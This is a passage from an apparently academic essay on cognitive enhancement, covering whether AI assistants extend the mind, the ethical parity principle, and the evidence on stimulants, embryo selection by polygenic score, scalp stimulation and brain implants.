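Their definition also requires that the person lose at least the full benefit when the extender is absent. In the invented essay scores from earlier, the student who goes from 60 to 85 and back to 60 loses all 25 points. The student who ends on 50 loses 35, which they would call atrophy. The student who ends on 70 loses only 15, because she has learned something worth ten points. A strict reading of the definition implies that the assistant that taught her most didn't extend her mind at all. It is more sensible to say that it extended her mind by 15 points and taught her the other ten, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the lines are sometimes blurry.

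Chalmers has reached a similar view about independence. Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers* quotes his prediction in a 2024 lecture that social AI systems "will decreasingly extend the mind" as they become more like agents. His *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* argues that the systems people talk to are quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. If that is right, what an assistant stores may be its own quasi-belief rather than the user's belief, a possibility that doesn't arise with Otto's notebook.

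In *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026) disagree with Hernández-Orallo and Vold. They think that an autonomous system can extend a person's mind, and that extending a mind does not always enhance it. They describe extension in terms of several dimensions of integration, and ask whether an AI system constitutes, complements or substitutes for what the person does. Using several dimensions seems an improvement, because a system's independence can vary separately from how closely it is coupled to its user. A system might act largely on its own initiative and still respond to its user many times a minute.

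In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025) discuss a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's stroke as she swings. She may feel that it is part of her arm, even though it anticipates her movements and alters them too quickly for her to notice. That feeling is a sign that an ordinary racket is responding to the player's intentions alone, but it isn't one here, because some of the purposeful adjustments begin in the racket. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think the classic conditions for an extended mind are inadequate for such cases because those conditions assume that the outside object originates nothing. They compare generative AI to clay that shapes itself by predicting what the potter will do.

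"Midtended" cognition is a proposed category between "intended" and "extended" cognition, and its name blends the two words. For example, a conference speaker calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring but can't find the word to criticize his writing. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it to finish the sentence. The word came from someone else but expresses an opinion the speaker already held. Midtended cognition occurs when an AI system keeps doing this while a person writes or draws, so that its contributions become part of her intentional creative process. It works on a finer scale than conversation, in which people exchange complete utterances, but a coarser scale than neural activity. The concept fits the drafting assistant well when it completes half a sentence at a time, but hardly fits when someone asks it for a whole essay.

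Clark himself is more welcoming of generative AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that humans by nature build hybrid thinking systems that fluidly take in non-biological resources, and that recognising this should change how people think about AI's threats and promises. This is a good answer to anyone who considers thinking with machines unnatural, but it doesn't show which machines have become part of a person's mind. People have also always hired others to do their work, and this doesn't usually make the employee part of the employer's mind.

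*Incorporating Machine-Others* (Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran, 2026) takes an enactivist approach, which treats thinking as something living beings do by interacting with their surroundings and with one another. It argues that language models have no autonomy, meaning that they do not sustain themselves and have no norms of their own. The agent that works all day is therefore autonomous in Hernández-Orallo and Vold's sense but not in this one, so part of the dispute is about what "autonomy" means. The paper concludes that a person and a model cannot strictly make sense of things together, as two people can, but it places most conversations with a model closer to social life than to the use of a tool. On this account, people incorporate the model in two ways. They gain particular skills that depend on it, and they adopt its ways of using language, which it derived from human writing.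 Adopting its language changes a person whether or not the model is ever part of her mind.

### Checking what the assistant says

Automatic endorsement causes the most trouble when applied to AI. Otto trusts his notebook without checking it. If he checked each entry, the notebook would work less like a memory and more like a reference book. A language model can state falsehoods fluently, so a careful user does check its output. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes automatic endorsement as the main way human-AI teams fail, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". The checking needed to catch a model's errors therefore also makes the model less a part of the user's mind.

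The condition that a person automatically endorse a tool's output can give odd results. The man who passes off AlphaGo's moves as his own has the program in his earpiece throughout the match, gets each move without effort and plays it without question. He endorses the output far more automatically than the student who argues with her assistant, yet she has the better claim to be thinking. Clark and Chalmers could reply that one match is too short to make the program a constant in his life, but it's hard to see why obeying it for ten more years would make him a Go player.

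Something can be part of a person's mind even if it contains errors. Otto's twin has the wrong address in his notebook, and Clark and Chalmers say he has a false belief, just as he would if he had misremembered. So a person could accept everything her AI assistant tells her, make many mistakes and still have an extended mind. It would be a worse mind than she had before, which supports Cassinadri and Bianchini's point that extending a mind need not enhance it.

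One way to ease the conflict is to trust the assistant automatically for some things and not for others. Clark and Chalmers allow this with people, suggesting that a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold a diner's beliefs about which meals she likes best but none of her other beliefs. The historian could likewise trust her assistant to find the right page of her notes, because it has done so for years, and still check what it tells her about a battle she has never studied. This works only if she can tell the two kinds of answer apart, which is difficult when a fluent reply mixes them.

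Another response is to drop the requirement of automatic endorsement. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recommends the idea of AI extenders because it doesn't include this requirement. In the translation example, much of the coupled system's quality comes from the user's corrections. The extender idea fits the student better than Otto's model does. But the extender now resembles a good research assistant, and the reason for counting it as part of her mind has to be her control over the work rather than her trust.

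Meacham and Prado Casanova (2018), in *The Over-Extended Mind?*, doubt that closer coupling is always desirable. They worry that if nobody can separate the person's contribution from the device's, it becomes hard to say who is responsible for the result. They suggest that designers should sometimes deliberately interrupt the flow of information to keep some distance between the user and the device. Cuffari and colleagues have a related worry that chatbots offer little of the friction of talking to a friend who gets tired or disagrees. An assistant that showed its sources and asked for the user's view before answering would restore some of that distance. It would also extend the user's mind less by the 1998 conditions, which is a reason not to use those conditions to measure how good an assistant is.

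### What each answer means for enhancement

If an assistant is part of a student's mind, it meets the requirement that an enhancement alter the person's own functioning. Going from 60 to 85 would then be a change in what she can do, even if she drops back to 60 without the assistant, since losing it would be like losing the use of part of her brain. Nyholm held that AI genuinely enhances a person only if it is part of her extended mind and she deserves credit for the result. Being part of the mind isn't sufficient by either his standard or the definition adopted earlier. Otto's notebook, for example, extends his mind but only makes up for a memory that disease has damaged. Hernández-Orallo and Vold point out that enhancement in general doesn't require extending the mind either, because a drug can enhance thinking that takes place entirely inside the head.

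If the assistant is not part of her mind, the same 25 points are simple augmentation in Erler and Müller's sense, and only what the assistant changes in her could count as enhancement. Her judgement could improve after months of answering its objections. She could also pick up the habits of language that Cuffari and colleagues describe, though a student who adopts a chatbot's phrasing may write worse than before.

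The answer is mixed for the midtended category. When the assistant completes the writer's sentences and she accepts or rejects each suggestion, her writing process has changed and may have improved, but some of the improvement comes from outside her. It is reasonable to call her enhanced if she still directs the work, and less so as the assistant's suggestions begin to determine what she is trying to say.

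Most of these views suggest that an AI agent that works alone all day is not part of its user's mind. The user may learn something from the agent's report, as she would from a colleague's, but her own thinking was no better than usual before she read it, however good the report is.

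## Whether it matters morally that a means works inside the body

Classing a stimulant as an enhancement and most uses of an AI assistant as simple augmentation doesn't settle whether they differ morally. The bioethicist Erik Parens thinks that "means matter morally", so two interventions with the same result can differ ethically because of how they produce it. As Danaher reports in *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement*, Parens has suggested that external means are less objectionable than internal ones. On that view, a student who takes Adderall has something to justify that a student who uses an AI assistant doesn't, even if their essays improve equally.

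Parens has since moderated his position. The Hastings Center's 2014 announcement of his book *Shaping Our Selves* describes his proposal for a "binocular" habit of thinking that combines the insights of enhancement's critics and enthusiasts. His original slogan covers two claims. It may matter how an intervention works, for instance whether it teaches the student to reason or reasons in her place. It may also matter whether it works inside her head. Under Neil Levy's ethical parity principle, location does not matter in itself.

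### Strong and weak parity

Levy put forward two versions of the principle in his 2007 book *Neuroethics*, and Heinrichs (2017), in *Against Strong Ethical Parity*, compares them. The strong version depends on the extended mind thesis:

1. External aids to thought can be parts of a person's mind.
2. Everything that contributes to the workings of a mind has the same moral value.
3. So, other things equal, changing an external aid is morally on a par with changing the brain.

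Levy leaves the second premise unstated, but Heinrichs points out that the argument is invalid without it. The premise is also hard to believe. *The Extended Mind, Ethical Parity and the Replaceability Criterion* (2018), a post on Danaher's blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a single neuron, which is certainly inside the brain but which Danaher could lose without harm. If parts of the brain can differ this much in value, Otto's notebook could be part of his mind without its theft being as bad as brain damage.

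The weak version doesn't need the extended mind thesis:

1. Thinking depends on external aids as well as on the brain, whether or not those aids are parts of the mind.
2. There is some reason to object to a particular change to the brain.
3. The same reason applies to a change in an external aid.
4. So, other things equal, the change to the aid is objectionable to the extent that the reason applies.

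Heinrichs gives the example of a prankster who disrupts someone doing sums on paper, either by covering the paper or by using magnetic stimulation on the part of her brain that does the calculating. The objection that he ruined her sum applies to both methods, but the objection that he might have injured her applies only to the stimulation. The weak principle is therefore hard to reject. It rules out "because it's in the brain" as a complete answer, but it settles very little else until someone gives a reason for objecting.

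Neither version makes medical risk irrelevant. Heinrichs notes that Levy prefers a low-risk procedure to a high-risk one with the same effect, and that most invasive procedures are high-risk. The phrase "other things equal" sets such risks aside so that we can ask whether anything else is wrong with acting on the brain.

Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel have a different objection to parity. They argue that direct interventions bypass people's psychological capacities and so produce states that people control less and that reflect less of who they are. Levy defended parity against them in an Oxford seminar, arguing that an intervention should be judged by how it affects the person. He can agree that losing control is a bad effect but deny that only brain interventions cause it. In *Mental Integrity, Neurotechnology, and Extended Mind Thesis*, Buller (2025) traces much of the alarm about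 neurotechnology to the opposite belief, that direct interventions undermine rational autonomy in a way that persuasion and manipulation do not. But an app that exploits its user's inattention also bypasses her reasoning, without intervening directly in her brain.

### Two uses that pull against each other

Levy uses parity mainly to make people more comfortable with brain interventions. In *Rethinking neuroethics in the light of the extended mind thesis*, he argues that if the mind extends beyond the skull, interventions in the brain can't be especially problematic just because they are internal. Danaher, in an article for the IEET, explains how this supports enhancement. On this argument, changing external aids is on a par with changing the brain, and we have no objection in principle to changing external aids, so we should have none to changing the brain. For example, someone who is happy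 to buy a smarter phone should not object in principle to a smart pill.

The other use is to make people more worried about changes to external aids. If it would be wrong to delete someone's memories by surgery, perhaps it is also wrong to delete the information on her phone. In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink report Carter and Palermos's suggestion that deliberately destroying a phone that has become part of someone's thinking could count as a neurological assault.

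These two uses are in some tension. Parity requires the two verdicts to match, but it doesn't determine which one to revise. The argument for smart pills works only if people are right to be relaxed about external aids. That is easy to accept for notebooks, but less obvious for an AI assistant that may leave its user worse at reasoning. Anyone who objects to the assistant for that reason should object equally to a pill with the same effect, and parity then counts against the pill.

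Philosophers also use parity to test other people's objections. John Harris argues that altering people's emotions to make them behave better would take away their "freedom to fall", the freedom to choose and do wrong. *Moral Bio-Enhancement, Freedom, Value, And The Parity Principle* doubts that his objection is compatible with Levy's principle. If the freedom to do wrong is so valuable, a non-biological method that removed it should be just as objectionable as a drug that did. Harris would have to accept that or identify another difference between the two methods.

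Treating an aid as part of the mind can also burden its user. Clowes and colleagues imagine Janet, a recruitment consultant who relies on an AI system that turns out to discriminate between candidates. Much of the blame seems to fall on the developer if the system is merely a tool, but on Janet if it is part of her mind, because the biased decisions then came from her own cognitive apparatus. That would be harsh if she could not inspect the system. The weak principle avoids this result because it doesn't imply that the system is part of Janet.

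### Integration, replaceability and consciousness

In *Neuroethics and the Ethical Parity Principle* (2014), DeMarco and Ford reject the strong principle, including its reliance on the extended mind thesis, and revise the weak one. Their version, which Danaher quotes for the IEET, treats a change to an external aid as on a par with a *functionally similar* change to the brain, to the extent that the same reasons for accepting or rejecting it apply to both. A pill that improves recall should therefore be compared with an assistant that finds the historian's notes, not with one that writes her book. DeMarco and Ford would first ask whether it is permissible to alter a function such as memory or mood. If it is, we still have to ask how well each method works, what side effects it has and how it affects society.

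Danaher uses notebooks and smartphones to illustrate three differences between internal and external memory that seem to break strong parity. Some AI assistants now record what their users tell them, and the companies that run these assistants can change or withdraw the underlying model, which raises the question of whether the differences still hold.

The first difference is that memories in the brain are integrated with the rest of the mind. Remembering something changes the memory, whereas the address in Otto's notebook stays as he wrote it. Memories also affect what a person perceives and wants. Tampering with a brain's memory system is therefore likely to have wider effects than tampering with a notebook.

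An assistant with a memory is less static than a notebook. Suppose the historian's assistant wrongly records that she thinks a certain archive is unreliable. It might then leave that archive out of its answers on many subjects, and if the company changes the model, all of its answers could shift at once. Both effects are broad, but they reach her beliefs only through what she reads, so she has a chance to object. She would have no such chance if she suffered damage to her hippocampus, which the brain needs to form long-term memories. But the chance to object protects her only if she checks the answers, and she will check them less as she comes to trust the assistant the way Otto trusts his notebook.

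Integration also has several dimensions. Philosophical Disquisitions lists criteria from Richard Heersmink that include how reliable and durable an aid is, how much its user trusts it and how closely it is tailored to her. An assistant with years of records may be better tailored to the historian than any notebook, but it is less durable if the company can replace the model overnight.

Replaceability is the clearest difference in Danaher's examples. Someone whose phone breaks can buy another, though she may lose some pictures and messages. Henry Molaison, whose surgeons removed part of his hippocampus in the 1950s to treat his epilepsy, permanently lost the ability to form certain kinds of long-term memory. Heinrichs holds that an irreplaceable contributor to a mental process generally matters more than a replaceable one, but he distinguishes between short-term and long-term replaceability.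 Philosophical Disquisitions explains that stealing a blind person's cane while she is walking home does serious harm, even though she can easily replace it later.

Withdrawing an assistant the night before a deadline is like stealing the cane. In the longer term, the historian can switch to a rival, and she may lose little if her notes are in ordinary files. She could still lose the assistant's record of her interests, which a rival can't reproduce unless the company lets her export it. A company can also withdraw the same assistant from millions of people on the same day, whereas nobody could take away that many people's notebooks at once. On the strong principle, the company would have to know which of those people had the assistant as part of their mind. Clowes and colleagues point out that this would require monitoring how people use it. On the weak principle, the company need only ask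 what harm withdrawal does and whether notice or an export tool would prevent it.

Things inside the body can sometimes be replaced too, however. A stimulant works in the brain, and when its effect wears off, another pill can restore it. Danaher imagines a future in which people can swap brain parts as easily as batteries. He thinks destroying a brain part would still be wrong then, though perhaps less wrong than it is now.

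The last difference is that internal memories shape how the world appears to a person, while information on a phone enters her conscious experience mostly when she looks at it. The same seems true of information held by an AI assistant. If the company deletes the historian's records while she is on holiday, her experience of the beach doesn't change, but losing her own memories might change how she understands her life.

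But an external change can also be more worrying because the user isn't conscious of it. Suppose the company quietly adjusts the assistant to favour certain interpretations of a war. The historian feels nothing and sees only the usual fluent answers. One reason to object to secretly altering someone's brain is that she can't notice the change and resist it, and that applies here too. The weak principle handles this kind of case well. The three differences show that changing the brain often does more harm than changing an external aid, but each is a matter of degree, and an assistant can be more like the brain in one respect and more like the notebook in another.

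### Danaher's argument for changing the brain

People usually treat the three differences as reasons not to intervene in the brain. Danaher accepts the differences but argues that they can also favour intervening. If brain processes are so closely tied to conscious experience, improving them may be especially valuable. He develops this argument for moral enhancement, which improves moral judgement or behaviour. Internal moral enhancement acts directly on the brain, for example with a drug that increases empathy, while external moral enhancement changes something outside it. Danaher's examples of the external kind include an app that turns charitable giving into a game and a bracelet that gives its wearer an electric shock when he is about to misbehave.

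Suppose that both methods make people behave equally well. Danaher argues that the internal one is still likely to be better politically, for reasons that run roughly as follows:

1. Governments make coercive decisions for people who are moral equals, and such decisions are more legitimate when people can understand them and take part in making them.
2. External moral enhancement increasingly relies on algorithms that recommend actions without giving people reasons they can follow.
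3. Internal enhancement is more likely to change how people perceive and understand moral questions.
4. So internal enhancement is likely to do more for legitimacy, or less damage to it.

If shock bracelets made every member of a legislature vote the right way on a bill, neither the members nor the public would understand why the bill was right. Someone who judged procedures only by their results would still be satisfied. By contrast, Danaher thinks a drug that increased the members' empathy during the debate could help them notice considerations they had missed, and that this sensitivity might last. He also expects people who rely on moral apps to become complacent and less able to judge for themselves, as he says has happened with satellite navigation.

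He presents this as a bet about existing trends, and doesn't claim that internal enhancement is always better or that anyone should pursue moral enhancement at all. Nicholas Agar objects that internal enhancement is riskier. A pharaoh who wants a pyramid built could try to strengthen his workers with drugs and grafted limbs, or he could give them machines for hauling stone. The machines are clearly better, because they don't have to be integrated with a delicate human body. Danaher replies that the risks of internal enhancement are a reason to develop it carefully, but don't show that external enhancement is better, since it has political drawbacks of its own.

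A more serious objection concerns the second premise. A book of moral philosophy is an external aid, and it improves moral reasoning by giving arguments. Danaher grants that a digital assistant that worked like a book would be unobjectionable, but thinks such an assistant is unlikely because much of the appeal of these devices is that they save people from thinking. The examples in his 2019 paper are mostly apps that prompt or reward their users. An AI assistant can give arguments or just a verdict, depending on what the user asks for, so the premise is much more plausible for some uses of AI than for others.

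Galletti (2023), in *Internal and external moral enhancements*, argues that the third premise has the same problem. A drug that strengthens someone's sense of justice may make her choices fairer without any reflection, so Danaher's complaint that the algorithm does the moral weighing for us could also be made about a drug. Danaher answers this kind of objection by arguing that a more empathetic disposition can gradually become part of a person's character, whereas an automated device tends to exclude her from the decision. Galletti replies that if a judge never agreed to take the drug, the gradual absorption of its effects into his character looks like manipulation. Conversely, someone who knows about a nudge (a change in how choices are presented that steers people without forbidding anything) and welcomes it can make the resulting habit her own.

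Galletti thinks two conditions can remove the worry about automation, whether an intervention works inside or outside the body. One is that the person knows about the intervention and endorses it. The other is that it improves her capacity to reflect rather than targeting her automatic responses. A drug that helped her reason about moral questions would meet the second condition, and so would a "boost", which teaches people a skill or rearranges information so they can use skills they already have. Galletti suggests replacing the contrast between internal and external with one between "high" interventions, which target reflection, and "low" ones, which target automatic dispositions.

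This is a better distinction for AI assistants too. An assistant that asks a user for her reasons before giving a verdict is a high intervention in Galletti's sense, while one that sets a default and relies on her not changing it is a low one. One company could offer both in the same app. If this is the difference Parens has in mind, he is right that means matter, but it is not the difference between means that work inside the body and means that work outside it.

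### Which methods people say they would use

Surveys might show whether the public shares Parens's preference for external means. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, ran two laboratory studies in Graz, Austria, with 203 and 197 participants. People read short descriptions of enhancement methods and rated, from 1 to 6, whether they would use each one to improve their own cognitive abilities. These are the average ratings from the first study:

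| Method | Group | Average rating |
|---|---|---:|
| Working memory training | Active | 4.80 |
| Neurofeedback training | Active | 4.23 |
| Game-based training | Active | 4.20 |
| Electrical brain stimulation | Passive | 3.37 |
| Drugs | Passive | 3.11 |
| Genetic enhancement | Passive | 2.62 |
| Brain-machine interface | Passive | 2.31 |

"Active" methods require the user to put in time and effort. Neurofeedback, for example, teaches people to control their brain activity by showing it to them as they practise. "Passive" methods require much less time and effort. The active methods averaged 4.41 and the passive ones 2.85, a very large difference by the standards of psychology. The second study left out genetic enhancement and found almost the same gap, 4.46 to 3.01.

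People preferred training to drugs, genes and implants, which looks like support for Parens, but the ratings alone can't show whether they disliked internal means or preferred effort. Every passive method acts directly on the brain or genes, and every active method works through practice. Neither study included an AI assistant, which would help to separate the two explanations because it works outside the body and can require very little effort.

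Effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Who Wants to Enhance Their Cognitive Abilities?* (Grinschgl, Berdnik and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study of 257 people, initially listed brain-machine interfaces among the active methods because using one can take intensive training. Participants' ratings nevertheless grouped them with the passive methods, and in the 2026 paper they had the lowest ratings of all. Brain stimulation through the scalp, which requires no surgery, was the most acceptable passive method. This suggests that people were responding partly to how invasive a method is.

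The reasons people gave support this. In the second study, health concerns appeared in 45 per cent of the 368 answers rejecting a passive method, and safety concerns in 35 per cent. Only 8 per cent included the objection that the improvement was inauthentic, and 5 per cent that it was unnatural. Levy could accept most of these answers, because parity allows people to prefer the safer of two methods. The most common reason for rejecting active methods was the effort they take, which casts doubt on the idea that people value hard work for its own sake.

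Grinschgl and colleagues asked what people would do themselves, and someone can refuse an implant without thinking it wrong for others to have one. The participants were mostly young and well educated, and they took part in 2023, when AI assistants were still new to most people. A large, representative survey could show which methods people would resist, and whether they still object to a pill once they believe it is as safe as an assistant and does the same thing. But even that survey couldn't show that internal means are morally worse, because most people could be mistaken.

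## How drugs, genes, implants and AI assistance differ

Health and safety were the main reasons participants in Graz gave for rejecting drugs, brain stimulation and implants. Whether those worries are justified depends on the method, and so does the size of the benefit. The methods people can buy have drawbacks that differ greatly, and their effects are weaker than those of the perfectly effective, harmless memory pill that philosophers often discuss as a hypothetical.

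### Stimulants

Healthy people who take drugs to think better are most likely to take modafinil, methylphenidate or dextroamphetamine. Doctors prescribe modafinil for narcolepsy and methylphenidate, often under the name Ritalin, for ADHD. Dextroamphetamine is the main ingredient of Adderall. All three drugs affect dopamine and other chemicals that carry signals between brain cells, though researchers don't know exactly how this would improve thinking.

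*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies that compared one of these drugs with a placebo in healthy adults who were not sleep-deprived. Because the studies used different tests, it divided each difference between drug and placebo by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, an effect of 0.2 on this scale is small and 0.8 is large.

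| Drug | Studies | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Modafinil | 14 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.21 |
| Methylphenidate | 24 | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.32 |
| Dextroamphetamine | 10 | 0.21 | −0.06 to 0.47 |

An effect of 0.21 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and an effect of 0.12 would move them to about the 55th. Roberts and colleagues report no effect for dextroamphetamine, but their best estimate for it is the same as for methylphenidate. The dextroamphetamine results vary so much that the true average could be zero or twice the estimate.

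Methylphenidate helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42), and made no noticeable difference to switching between tasks. Modafinil clearly improved only the updating of working memory (0.28), or replacing old information with new during a task. The true averages may be lower, because another 22 papers lacked usable figures and many of them reported no effect. But an earlier review that Roberts and colleagues discuss found that modafinil helps people more when they have missed sleep. If the same is true of Adderall, the student who writes through the night may gain more than these averages suggest, but much of the gain would come from staying awake.

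Tests of recall and attention are much simpler than writing an essay. Bowman, Coghill and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tried the same three drugs on a harder task, the knapsack problem. Participants saw 10 or 12 items, each with a weight and a value, and had four minutes to look for the most valuable combination that stayed under a weight limit. Twelve items allow 4,096 combinations, so people do better in that time with a systematic approach than by trying combinations at random.

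Forty healthy people aged 18 to 35 came to four sessions, each at least a week apart. At each session they took a different capsule, either one of the drugs or a placebo, and neither they nor the experimenters knew which. An hour and a half later they tried eight knapsack problems, twice each. They found the best combination about half the time, and the drugs didn't significantly change that. On the drugs, they filled their knapsacks with a slightly lower average value.

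The drugs did increase effort. People on methylphenidate spent almost as long on the easiest problems as they did on the hardest ones after a placebo. They also moved items in and out of the knapsack about six more times per problem, and about seven more on dextroamphetamine. Modafinil's effects on effort were smaller and not statistically significant. But on all three drugs each move added less value, and people's first full knapsack had less in common with the best one, which suggests they searched more randomly. People whose moves were better than average on the placebo tended to be worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa.

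Bowman and colleagues conclude that the drugs make people more motivated but lower the quality of their effort. They tested only single doses and one kind of puzzle, the knapsack problem, and persistence may help more with an essay. Still, the result is a reason to be sceptical when students report that a stimulant helps, because people can easily mistake extra effort for better work.

Stimulants can be addictive and can affect the heart. Modafinil seems less risky in both respects, but governments restrict both. A single dose wears off, people normally choose for themselves whether to take it, and their children don't inherit the effect. The manufacturer can't change what a pill does after someone has swallowed it.

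### Choosing among embryos

Parents could in principle influence a child's intelligence genetically by editing an embryo's DNA or by choosing among several embryos. Companies already sell tests to guide that choice. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*, Nucleus Genomics says it can screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and offer predictions about height, eye colour and intelligence.

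Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that researchers make such predictions by looking for DNA variants that are more common in people with more of some trait, and estimating how much each variant contributes. A variant linked to height might add between 0.1 and 1 millimetre. An embryo's polygenic score is the sum of these estimates across its DNA, and parents using IVF can have the embryo with the highest score implanted. Porneso thinks ranking needs at least five embryos and works better with ten or more, which makes it a poor fit for infertile couples.

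Under simple assumptions, the expected gain over picking an embryo at random is:

**gain in IQ points = *E* × 0.71 × *r* × 15**

*E* is how far above the couple's average the top embryo is likely to score, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten, so doubling the number of embryos increases the gain by only a third. The factor of 0.71 is included because the scores of one couple's embryos vary less than those of unrelated people. The term *r* is the strength of the association between score and intelligence within families, and 15 is the standard deviation of IQ.

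Most of the disagreement is about *r*. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated an average gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the technology of the time, but polygenic scores have since improved. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports a within-family association of about 0.45 after correcting for measurement error in the intelligence tests. With that value of *r*, the formula gives a gain of about 5.5 points for five embryos and 7 for ten.

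Companies can present the same prediction in a way that makes it look larger. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports a projected difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos. That is close to the gap the formula implies between the highest and lowest scorers, which is twice the gain from choosing the highest scorer instead of a random embryo. If Nucleus means this gap, about seven points is the more relevant figure, because few parents would deliberately choose the lowest scorer.

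Even seven points may be too optimistic. The 0.45 comes from a commercial score whose developers keep their method secret, although they repeated their main analyses with a score built from public data. Other scores have predicted less well within families. Emily Merchant, whose criticisms appear in a UC Davis article, says that a score for educational attainment accounts for about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Siblings share a family environment, so some of the apparent genetic effect on schooling probably came from growing up in a better-off home.

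Merchant also says that the schooling score explains almost none of the variation among people of colour, but *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports that about two thirds of the effect for cognitive ability remains among African Americans. The difference in traits may explain some of the disagreement. In both cases, scores based mostly on people of European ancestry predict less well for everyone else. Scores can also go out of date. Porneso gives the extreme example of a score for educational achievement based on women in the sixteenth century, which would predict nothing about achievement today.

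The outcome for any one child is even less certain than the average. If siblings' IQs correlate at about 0.5, a child chosen from ten embryos for an expected gain of seven points would still fall below the average for that couple's potential children about one time in five. For height, Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports that in 28 real families, the child with the highest predicted height was the tallest in only seven and was shorter than the family average in five.

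Nobody has yet compared adults who were selected as embryos for intelligence with adults who were not, so all these gains remain predictions. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025), a professional body for fertility specialists, announced that screening embryos for diseases influenced by many genes was not ready for clinical practice. ASRM's *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026) adds that doctors should not use such screening to select nonmedical traits.

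### Designing another person

An adult can refuse a pill, but a child has no say in her parents' choice of embryo. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas based a well-known objection to genetic enhancement on this point in *The Future of Human Nature*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People can see themselves as the authors of their own lives, and as one another's equals, partly because no other person designed them.
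2. Parents who enhance a child genetically build their own intentions into the child's body.
3. A child can question her upbringing and eventually reject it, but she can't argue with her genes or change them back.
4. So genetic enhancement gives parents a power over the child that she can never reverse, and she may find it harder to see her life as her own.

Habermas makes an exception for genetic changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can reasonably assume that the child would agree to them. That assumption doesn't extend to a talent for mathematics that comes with the parents' hope that she will become a mathematician.

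Genes and upbringing differ less than the third premise implies. Nobody can undo a childhood spent at the piano, and a predicted gain of a few IQ points does much less to determine the course of a life. Selecting an embryo, unlike editing one, also doesn't alter any particular child. If the parents had picked another embryo, a different child would exist. But part of Habermas's objection survives, because it also concerns how parents and children regard each other. Parents who have paid for a clever child may expect one, even though the embryo's score doesn't guarantee it.

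People are more suspicious of such choices because of the history of eugenics. The twentieth-century movement used socially biased controls and inducements, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, advocates of enhancement must therefore show how their proposals differ. Ball (2026), in *There is a word for this, and that word is ‘eugenics’*, applies the term to a company that lets parents choose among embryos. Fekete (2026), in *Yes, we can! But should we?*, uses it more narrowly for selecting an approved human type by controlling reproduction.

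On the narrower definition, parents who make their own choice are not practising eugenics, because no authority has decided what type of child they should have. This difference matters because coercion was a large part of what made the old movement so terrible. But the absence of coercion doesn't remove the worry that ranking embryos by expected IQ treats some possible people as better than others, or that many parents making the same choice could reinforce existing prejudices.

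Genetic choices can also affect later generations. A child passes on half of her DNA, so if her partner's genes are average, her children would inherit about half of any genetic advantage. Editing is more worrying because descendants who never agreed to it could inherit a harmful mistake.

### Brain stimulation and implants

Transcranial direct current stimulation, or tDCS, uses electrodes on the scalp to pass a weak current through part of the brain, which makes that part more excitable. People can buy a device or build one at home. Its results are mixed. Grinschgl and colleagues describe a meta-analysis in which electrical stimulation helped more when people received it while learning than while taking a test. Even then, the benefit depended on the dose and on which electrode the researchers used.

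*The Downsides of Cognitive Enhancement* describes a 2013 experiment by Iuculano and Cohen Kadosh in which stimulating one area of the brain helped people learn numerical material but made their use of it less automatic. Stimulating another area had the opposite effects. If such trade-offs are common, testing only the function that improved will overstate the benefit to the person. The knapsack experiment raises a similar problem for stimulants, since someone who measured only effort would have thought the drugs worked very well.

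Stimulation through the scalp seems safe in the short term, according to Erler and Müller, but researchers know less about long-term use. Implants are much riskier. The operation can cause scarring, bleeding, infection and brain damage, and an attacker who took over the device could harm the wearer or other people.

So far, implants have mainly helped patients. People with paralysis have used brain-computer interfaces to control tablets, wheelchairs, speech synthesisers and robotic limbs. Healthy people normally can't control a tablet by thought, so Erler and Müller think some of these devices arguably count as therapeutic enhancements. But they give patients a new way to act on their thoughts rather than improving their thinking. This ability may transform a patient's life, but it would add little for someone who can already type.

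As of late 2026, no trial had shown that an implant improves the thinking of a healthy person. Elon Musk's company Neuralink aims eventually to connect healthy people to AI, but evidence may come slowly because operating on a healthy brain to test a device is hard to justify. The best evidence will probably continue to come from patients, but a device that restores a damaged memory might not improve a normal one.

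### The methods compared

AI assistants have no single effect size comparable to modafinil's 0.12, because their effects can range from adding an error to a good paragraph to writing a whole essay for someone who couldn't have started it.

| | Stimulants | Embryo selection | Stimulation through the scalp | Brain implants | AI assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What it changes** | Brain chemistry, for some hours | Which child is born | How excitable parts of the brain are | Brain activity, or the devices it can control | The work, and sometimes the user's skills |
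| **Effect in healthy people** | About 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations on tests; uncertain for dextroamphetamine | Not yet measured; predicted gain of about 2.5 to 7 IQ points | Mixed, sometimes with losses elsewhere | No cognitive gain shown | Depends on the task and how the person uses it |
| **Main risks** | Addiction, heart problems | Poor prediction, false expectations | Unknown effects of long-term use | Bleeding, infection, brain damage, hijacking | Errors, manipulation, loss of skill |
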